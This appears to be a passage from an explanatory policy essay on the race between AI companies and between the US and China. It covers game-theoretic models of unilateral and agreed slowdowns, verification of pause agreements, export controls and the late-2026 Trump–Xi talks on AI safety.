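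Restraint can also be rational when the risk is low, if each country can see what the other is doing and respond at once. Neither can then race alone, so the choice is between both holding back, which is worth 3, and both racing, which is worth only 1.8 even in the first row. In practice, though, cheating takes time to detect, and a cheat may gain a useful lead before then.

### The arguments for and against racing

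Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is in nobody's interest, not even the likely winner's. They assume, for the sake of argument, that the first country to control artificial general intelligence could dominate all the others. But a country that expects its rival to gain such power has a reason to attack first. They also warn of AI that escapes human control, misuse by whoever controls it, and disruptions that come too fast for society to recover.

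These dangers rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to doubt the others. If racing added five independent risks of 5 percent each, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 23 percent. These figures are hypothetical, though, and the true risk may be too low to change anyone's best choice.

They also doubt that winning would bring domination, and they think a country can influence whether its opponent races. They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, and supporters of racing often claim to face such an opponent. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that an AI regulator would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", as Fortune (2026) reports.

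Others see a lead over authoritarian states as a safeguard in itself. In a May paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic wrote, "Democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment." The company argues that the leaders can shape the technology's rules and norms. In the November essay, Amodei gives this as one of his reasons for opposing a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake."

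A lead can also give a company or country time to be cautious. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by Mowshowitz, reports that Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is even larger. A company with a year's lead, unlike one with a week's, can spend six months on safety and stay ahead. This argument is sound, but a lead makes people safer in this way only if the leader uses some of it for safety. And if the Chinese government also believes that its security depends on being ahead, no lead can satisfy both countries. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of treating its views on China as articles of faith.

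### How far ahead are the leaders?

Amodei says that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

Google kept releasing models in the meantime. It brought out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. The last was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says ranks first on an index of coding agents. The releases show that Anthropic couldn't count on Google to wait, but not that Google sped up because Anthropic slowed down, since Google must have trained these models earlier.

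According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that an earlier delay, holding back the Mythos model from February to June, had also probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In its stock market filing, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Yet investors clearly didn't panic when it announced the six-week delay. Its shares rose about 7 percent that morning, though this is weak evidence of what they thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

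Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that his waiting period would delay American companies by about two months. If Chinese companies did not slow down, that delay would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead.

The gap in hardware is much wider. The Decoder reports that, according to an analysis cited by Anthropic, the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies stay close despite this because they smuggle chips, rent American ones in foreign data centres, and copy American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges for this purpose through about 24,000 fraudulent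 accounts. These claims need independent confirmation, because Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips and has a commercial interest in stopping the copying.

### What one company's restraint achieves

The arrival of one competitor, Celera, in 1998 was enough to speed up the Human Genome Project, and frontier AI has several competitors. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies racing through the same transition as in his work on risk ceilings, from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts. At full speed, the transition again takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe.

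Gan considers three companies, each choosing how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning the market, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. Gan asks how much a month's industry-wide delay would have to reduce the danger for a company to accept its share of the delay.

1. If all three companies wait together, each loses only 0.25 percent of what it hopes to gain, because the gain comes a month later. A month's delay is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the danger by 0.25 percent.
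2. A company that waits alone also loses some of its chance of winning the market, worth a further 2.5 percent.
3. Its own delay removes only a third as much danger as a delay by all three.
4. It therefore waits only if a month's delay by everyone would reduce the danger by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent.

A company deciding alone therefore requires 33 times as much safety for each month of delay as the three companies would if they decided together. Most of the difference comes from competition for the market. The table shows what happens under different rules.

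| | Computing power spent on capabilities | Length of the transition | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One holds back and the others respond | 0.06% for one, 35% for the others | Differs by company | 57% |
| Best common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Best common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

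In this example, one company that holds back almost completely achieves about 27 percent of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three companies. The other two also slow down, probably because they have one fewer rival to beat. If the prize were smaller, though, a little restraint by one company would make the others speed up.

The model can't measure how strong real competition is. Gan assumed that the companies would spend half their computing power on capabilities, then calculated how strong competition would have to be for them to do so. In the model, the companies also earn nothing from customers during the transition, so it understates the cost of an extremely slow pace. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule still lowers it to about 4 percent, but the reduction is much smaller.

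Gan finds one way to slow the companies without a speed limit. If each company immediately published every advance in capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would have as much reason to be careful as the industry as a whole. This partly supports Jeremy Howard's wish to open up AI research. But it would work only if companies published everything immediately, and foreign rivals could read it too.

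### If only one country slows down

The numbers are different for rival countries, because one starts behind and advances partly by copying the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stopped completely. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less left to copy as the gap closes. For these figures to hold, copying must account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

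In this model, the leader can stop for up to a year without losing its place. If it spends that year on safety research, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries stop for a year, the risk is only slightly lower, at 27 percent. An agreement helps mainly by allowing a longer pause, and a two-year pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

These results depend heavily on assuming that the danger ends everywhere as soon as the first country completes the transition, perhaps because that country can use its AI to protect everyone. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country finishes too, a two-year joint pause leaves the risk at 79 percent. A country that slows down alone is therefore relying on its own success to end the danger posed by its rival's AI.

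In the model, some domestic rules raise the global risk. One rule, much like a waiting period, requires companies to do their research with AI models from some months earlier. It lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 to 68 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 percent. It slows the leader mostly near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and lets a rival with weaker safeguards catch up. This is a serious objection to a long waiting period in one country, though a short one early on would presumably do less harm.

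The leader's one-year lead is an assumption, and it is about twice as long as Scher and colleagues' estimate for China. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, has as much computing power as the leader and doesn't rely on copying would need only 4.4 months to catch up. How much the leader can slow down therefore depends on how much Chinese companies really copy, and the best-known evidence of copying comes from the American companies that complain about it.

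### Why an agreement gets harder to keep

Two countries that agree to pause still have to worry about cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 from a pause that both respect and 1 from a race. A country that secretly carries on gets 3.2 if nobody catches it in time, and 1 if the other side does and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches

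(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1) = 32%

Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every cheat. But at that level of detection, a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three, and many governments would want better odds before trusting a rival.

Inspecting for cheating gets harder the longer a pause lasts. Companies keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster, even though the visible gap between the countries hasn't changed. Inspectors then have less time to catch it, and faster monitoring costs more.

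| Months into the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Value of racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 | 1 |

In Gan's model, an agreement between two countries to pause lasts about 19 months, after which both would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts nearly 32 months, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never starts. If inspectors' findings take two months to act on, it lasts about 11 months. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research extends it to about 25 months, because a safer pause is worth more to both. Gan chose the values of peace, cheating and racing himself, so the pattern is more informative than the exact durations.

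He also assumes that a country loses something valuable as soon as its rival overtakes it during the pause. If only the finish matters, a follower's cheating does not decide the race in his example, because the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first.

Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040, so the plan would need to last far longer than 19 months. Each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. An agreement that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove the reason Gan's window shrinks. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would do part of this by tracking new chips.

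### Relief from antitrust law, and a law for everyone

American companies would need legal protection to agree on a slower pace. Gan notes that the Justice Department judges qualifying research ventures and standard-setting by a "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. Shared safety tests could probably pass. It is less clear that an agreement to delay better products would, since customers would have to wait for something the companies would otherwise compete to sell. A statute that set the pace would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

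The nearest thing to a common arrangement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law later.

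Even if those steps became law, each company would still be free to race. In Gan's model, if audits pushed every company to raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the companies would respond by racing faster, and the risk would fall only from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common speed limit would reduce it to about 4 percent. The Accord may still be useful, because outside auditors could later check whether companies were obeying such a limit.

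### Export controls and the talks with China

Export controls are meant to lengthen the American lead and so leave more room to slow down. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In Gan's model, however, slowing copying helps the leader more. Halving the rate at which the follower copies extends the leader's 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity extends them to 13.3. These figures don't account for how hard each policy would be to carry out, but better security inside American companies seems to deserve as much attention as chips, and it needs no agreement from anyone else.

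The United States tightened its chip export controls just before the latest summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a rule announced on November 16 requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, so that Chinese companies can't use them in data centres there. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump also suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced. Amodei supports three chip export bills, which Mowshowitz lists as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

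These controls are in some tension with a deal to slow down. In Gan's model, an agreement lasts longer if China has fewer chips, because China takes longer to catch up. But if the Chinese government sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back permanently, it has less reason to let inspectors count its chips. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's proposed pause would require American and Chinese companies to stop together, with verification, and treats the proposal partly as an effort by the company to position itself.

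In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

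Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) mentions an agreement on minimum guardrails for AI safety but gives no details. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

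The presidents' meeting kept the subject on the agenda through November, but it is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session of its own. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that the details of the warning channel were still unsettled on the day of the summit. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump said at the summit that the United States opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI.

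Nothing the two countries have announced limits the speed of AI development or lets either inspect the other's data centres. A warning channel is worth having because it could prevent one of them from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack. But it carries only what a government chooses to report, so it can't reveal a secret training run.

### The new Congress

A law that binds every American company would have to come from the Congress that takes office in January 2027. Democrats will control both chambers, and calls for new restrictions are growing, but Democrats disagree about what to pass. When Amodei proposed a speed limit, Representative Casar replied, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Trump could still veto either a speed limit or a ban.

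Export controls may be easier to pass, since legislators who fear China and those who fear AI can both support them. An agreement with China depends more on the president. Congress can't negotiate one, and a formal treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, 11 more than the Democrats will have. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
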